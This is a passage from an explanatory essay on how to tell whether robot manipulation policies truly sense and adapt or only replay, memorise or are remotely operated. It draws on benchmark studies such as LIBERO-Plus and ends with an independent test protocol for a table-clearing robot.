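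A judge also has to rule out luck. Shieber compared a test to estimating how much of a board is red by throwing darts at it at random. By his calculation, a machine that could sensibly answer only half of all possible questions would get more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones right less than once in 500 tests.

This reasoning requires the judge to draw questions from the whole range, which seldom happens in robot tests. If the table-clearing robot always starts from one of 50 arrangements and nobody interferes, its makers need only prepare for what usually happens from those 50. A lookup table that covers the test could therefore be small enough to build, even though physical limits rule out one for every possible history.

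Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built such a table for the LIBERO household tasks, with about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations. In the example with 10 inputs a second, a table of exact histories that size would cover only the first five seconds. Their program instead searched for stored moments that resembled the current one in camera images, robot position, instruction and recent history, and blended the actions that had followed them.

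With no policy training, this program succeeded in 91.7 per cent of trials, compared with 97.7 per cent for π0.5, the best of the nine trained policies tested. When the program copied only the nearest demonstration, it still succeeded in 78.6 per cent.

Shieber's argument doesn't rule out this program, because the program doesn't need an exact match. Similar situations often call for similar actions, so one stored moment can serve for many others. But precise work allows less approximation. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) tried a similar method on Tool-Hang, a task that needs more precision and contact, and the method succeeded only 12 per cent of the time.

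For the eight trained policies that Grachev and colleagues could compare, the actions were also typically closer to some training example than a new human demonstration was. Memorising the examples would produce this pattern, but learning a consistent way of doing the task might too.

### Playing back a recording

Scripted behaviour is a set of actions that someone fixed in advance and that depend on what the agent senses in only a few foreseen ways or not at all. The purest case is the open-loop baseline, in which the robot repeats recorded actions at the recorded times and ignores its sensors. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021) used a learned version, a policy whose only input was the current time step.

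If the open-loop baseline passes a test, the test doesn't require a robot to sense anything. Another robot that passes may still use its sensors well, but its score isn't evidence of that. If the baseline succeeds in 60 per cent of trials and a policy in 95 per cent, the difference gives some idea of how much the policy gains by responding to what it senses.

In *DexArena* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, 3,222 of 4,112 demonstrations (78 per cent) succeeded again when the simulator restored their exact starting states and repeated their actions. The rate was 94 per cent for emptying a dustpan but 38 per cent for scooping up a tomato, probably because small errors matter more when the hand stays in contact with an object. Most tests vary the starting state, so a single recording would usually succeed less often.

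Playback is harder in the physical world, especially for a robot on wheels. *Mobile ALOHA* (2024) describes a six-second recording in which a robot turned 180 degrees and tapped a piece of paper. In 20 replays, the taps landed on average about 10 centimetres to the left of the original and were spread along a line about 20 centimetres long. That would be enough to miss a slot in a dish rack, so a wheeled robot that loads plates reliably is probably correcting its movements as it goes. An arm bolted to a table drifts much less, so its success is weaker evidence of sensing.

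An evaluator can also run the policy without its camera view. *DeRail* (2026) replaced the camera images with one constant average image. Success on LIBERO fell almost to zero even though the objects hardly move between trials, so these policies were not just repeating recordings. But the test can exaggerate how much a policy normally relies on its cameras, because a constant image is unlike anything in its training and may disrupt it for that reason alone. Moving one plate is a fairer test because the image still looks like a kitchen.

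### Changing one thing at a time

A perturbation test repeats a task with something changed, to see whether the behaviour adapts. The LIBERO benchmark needed such tests because its official trials use the same tasks, objects and instructions as the training demonstrations, with only slightly different starting positions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, took policies that they report score above 90 per cent on the standard test and changed the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings. After they moved the objects in one set of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time. *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?* found that OpenVLA succeeded only when the target was at one of two positions from its training, and even then at most half the time.

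When Zhou and colleagues put a tin of soup where a bottle of salad dressing had been, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still fetched the salad dressing. They concluded that high scores on LIBERO largely reflect rote memorisation.

The moved objects are stronger evidence for that conclusion than the missing bottle. The demonstrations show people completing tasks, so a policy trained on them has little chance to learn when to do nothing. Reaching for a bottle that isn't there is a fault, but it doesn't show that the policy ignores the bottle when it is there.

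Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates for four that scored above 90 per cent on the original tasks:

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Robot starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 80.1% | 76.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
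| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |

Some of these differences come from the cameras. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 95.3 per cent on the original tasks but 16.8 per cent after the main camera was moved. A wrist camera travels with the arm, so its view of the gripper and nearby objects stays much the same wherever the main camera is.

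A small drop in success rate can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT coped fairly well with reworded instructions, partly because it was ignoring the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one set of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it usually went for the soup anyway.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, showed that LIBERO requires little language understanding. They trained a small model that couldn't read and received only a code for each task. It scored 99.0, 100, 98.8 and 92.4 per cent on the benchmark's four sets of tasks, within one point of the best published result on three of them. On RoboCasa's kitchen tasks, the same kind of model scored 18.8 per cent, compared with a best result of 79.2, so that benchmark is much harder to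 pass this way. Jiang and colleagues add that other policies with high LIBERO scores may still be capable.

Newer policies vary widely in how well they cope with changed conditions. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports 98.1 per cent on LIBERO, but 59.8 per cent with the camera changed and 48.2 per cent with the robot's starting pose changed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 per cent on LIBERO, 96.2 per cent with a changed starting pose and 87.8 per cent across all the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. Learning from demonstrations therefore did not make the collapses of 2025 unavoidable.

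A good score on a perturbation test doesn't rule out a look-up table either. Grachev and colleagues' retrieval program succeeded in 82.4 per cent of 420 selected *LIBERO-Plus* trials, ahead of seven of the nine trained policies. It also lost fewer points than any of them. Its table had enough similar examples to cover the changes, so an evaluator would have to test it further from the demonstrations to find where it stops working.

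### Missing skill or narrow skill

One way a policy can memorise a test is by learning the exact test positions, but there is little sign of this on LIBERO. When Jiang and colleagues generated new starting positions by the official method, the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point. *HINT-WAM* (2026) reports 80.9 per cent success on random placements and 78.9 per cent on the fixed test placements.

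A policy can instead be fitted too closely to a narrow range of conditions. In the usual version of CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the robot attempts chains of five tasks and the blocks always start in the same poses. Jiang and colleagues varied those poses within the range the training data covered. A policy called X-VLA then completed an average of 3.14 tasks per chain, down from 4.17. It could still do many of the tasks, but the official score overstated how well it handled blocks in other starting poses.

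A policy may also have an ability that something else overrides. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another in the scene. Five of six policies then reached almost exclusively for the object's old place. π0.5 usually did so too, although its internal processing of the object's name was directed at the new place in the image.

To find out why, the researchers blocked two routes by which the instruction could affect π0.5's movements. In the image route, the object's name helps the policy pick out the object in the image. In the direct route, the words affect the action without going through the image. By a strict count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials, compared with none when the image route was blocked and 64 when the direct route was blocked.

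π0.5 could therefore use the image to find the moved object, but a learned link between the object's name and its usual place often won. In the original scenes both routes lead to the same spot, so an ordinary test can't reveal the conflict. By strengthening the image route and weakening the direct one, Zhang and colleagues raised success on one set of tasks with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without retraining. Neither block made the older π0 reach a moved object, so its ability to find one may really have been missing.

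The timing of a change also matters. *DeRail* switched the instruction to a different task partway through the run. On one benchmark, π0.5 completed the new task 90 per cent of the time when the switch came after 10 steps, but only 34 per cent when it came after 25. By then the gripper was often close to the original object, and the policy tended to continue the original task. An evaluator who changes the instruction only in the first few seconds could miss this failure.

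An engineer needs to know whether a skill is missing or overridden, because the repairs are different. For a householder, the plate is left on the table either way, so it matters more whether the change that caused the failure is likely to happen at home. A camera bolted to the robot's head won't shift by half a metre, but plates will be in different places every evening.

A fixed routine can be a good solution where conditions hardly change. A dishwasher, for example, runs the same programme whatever is inside it. *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (2023) describes a robot that lines up its gripper with an object and then plays back one recorded movement. This worked better than a learned policy on a range of everyday tasks when few demonstrations were available.

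*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) reports that playback handled many of 1,000 everyday tasks, including grasping, inserting and washing, after a single demonstration of each. It often failed when the robot had to adjust partway through, as in folding fabric. A maker can honestly sell such a robot for use at a fixed workstation, but an advertisement implying that it will work in any kitchen is misleading. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, told Xinhua that success rates can approach 100 per cent in controlled settings with enough training data, then fall sharply when the object or its surroundings change.

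### A person at the controls

In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt, then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. Viewers had noticed a person's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. The video was evidence that the robot's arms and hands could fold a shirt, but not that its software could direct them to do it.

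Judges can't reliably spot an operator from a robot's movements. In the earlier experiment with animated characters, only 8 of 20 people suspected a person controlled any of them. Robot policies are even harder to judge this way because many learn from recordings of operators and so move like them. When Figure's robots sorted packages on a livestream, Brett Adcock told Bloomberg there was "absolutely no teleoperation", according to Humanoid Guide. Adcock pointed out that a robot raised its left hand every time it turned to grab packages. Such regularity would be unusual for a human operator, but a script would also produce it.

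Disclosure is a simpler remedy, if the maker is honest. Under the UK's principles of robotics, published in 2010, users should always be able to "lift the curtain" and see how a robot works, as Angelica Lim explained in MIT Technology Review. For a demonstration, that would mean a notice in the video itself, because many viewers will never see a later correction. The notice should also specify whether a person moved the arms, chose each step or only took over when the robot got stuck, since "remote-controlled" could mean any of these.

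Competitions can require autonomy or give it extra credit. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, all track and other competitive events required full autonomy except the 100-metre and 400-metre hurdles. In the workplace contests, remote-controlled robots earned half points, so one that completed every task would tie with an autonomous robot that completed half of them. A buyer would need to tell the two apart, so the organisers should publish how each robot was controlled beside its score.

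The 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by a US defence research agency, allowed operators but made constant steering difficult. The organisers disrupted communications while a robot was working indoors, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds. If the connection worked for 5 seconds between 30-second blackouts, an operator who guided every movement could work only a seventh of the time, while a robot that could turn a valve on a single command could continue during the blackouts.

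This rule rewards autonomy without requiring anyone to detect an operator. It doesn't show how much the robot decided for itself, because a person may still have chosen every step. Cutting the connection can also stop a fully autonomous robot if its policy runs on a computer elsewhere, so the evaluator needs to know beforehand where the software is running.

### The runs nobody sees

A maker can mislead viewers with a video that is completely genuine. If a robot succeeds with probability p, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

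1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that clears the table one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. Its maker can then publish an uncut video of that unassisted run at normal speed, and viewers cannot tell the robot from one that succeeds every time.

Several successes in a row are better evidence than one if the maker announced the attempt in advance, as Figure did with its livestream. If the maker keeps filming and releases only the best series, viewers still need to know how many series it filmed.

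Researchers can make a similar mistake without hiding any videos if they test several of the versions of a policy that training produces and report the best. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and each gets 50 trials. The best will score about 88 per cent on average, by luck. Jiang and colleagues disclose that they chose their small model's results this way, from several versions tested on the benchmark itself. The bias is probably small at scores near 100 per cent, because luck can't raise them much. The general remedy is to choose a version with one set of trials and measure it with another.

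### A protocol for the table-clearing robot

The evaluator can design a test that guards against all four explanations. The test uses an outside observer who does not work for the maker and whose pay does not depend on the result.

1. **Fix the test.** The maker hands over one version of the software, and the observer keeps a copy. They publish the success condition, the pass line and the number of runs before the first run.
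2. **Bring unseen objects.** The observer prepares 30 table layouts, with positions drawn at random. Fifteen use the maker's usual dishes, and fifteen use dishes the maker has never seen.
3. **Disturb half the runs.** The robot attempts each layout twice, in random order. In one of the two runs, the observer moves an item that is still on the table by 20 centimetres, at a random time. Beforehand, a person steers the same robot through a few disturbed runs to check that the task is still possible.
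4. **Log the control signals.** The observer records all sensor readings, motor commands and network messages, with their times. If the software runs on the robot, the observer also cuts its outside connection for some of the runs.
5. **Report every run.** Each run gets a number before it starts. The observer publishes every result and video, including runs that somebody abandoned, and notes any human help.

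If the log shows the same motor commands for two different layouts, the robot is probably playing back a recording. The observer can also feed the recorded sensor readings into the saved copy of the software and compare its commands with those the robot received. If a person was steering, the two sets of commands won't match. Some policies, including π0.5, start each decision from random numbers, so the log has to include those numbers as well.

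Comparing commands can still miss an operator who only chooses between routines, for instance by sending "now the cup". Such a choice takes only one short message, so the robot's maker should have to explain every message that reaches the robot during a run.

Suppose these are the results, with no sign of an operator in the log:

| | Nothing moved | One item moved |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's dishes | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
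| New dishes | 12 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The robot succeeded in 27 of the 30 undisturbed runs and 12 of the 30 disturbed ones, a difference far too large to be chance. It succeeded in 23 of 30 runs with the maker's dishes and 16 of 30 with the new ones, but the observer would need more runs to confirm that difference. If the log shows that the arm usually went to the place where the moved item had been, the engineers know where to start looking for the cause.

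The robot might still be useful to a householder who sends it in after everyone has gone to bed, but probably not to a family with small children at the table. The 60 runs would take about 15 hours, at ten minutes a run plus five to reset the table.
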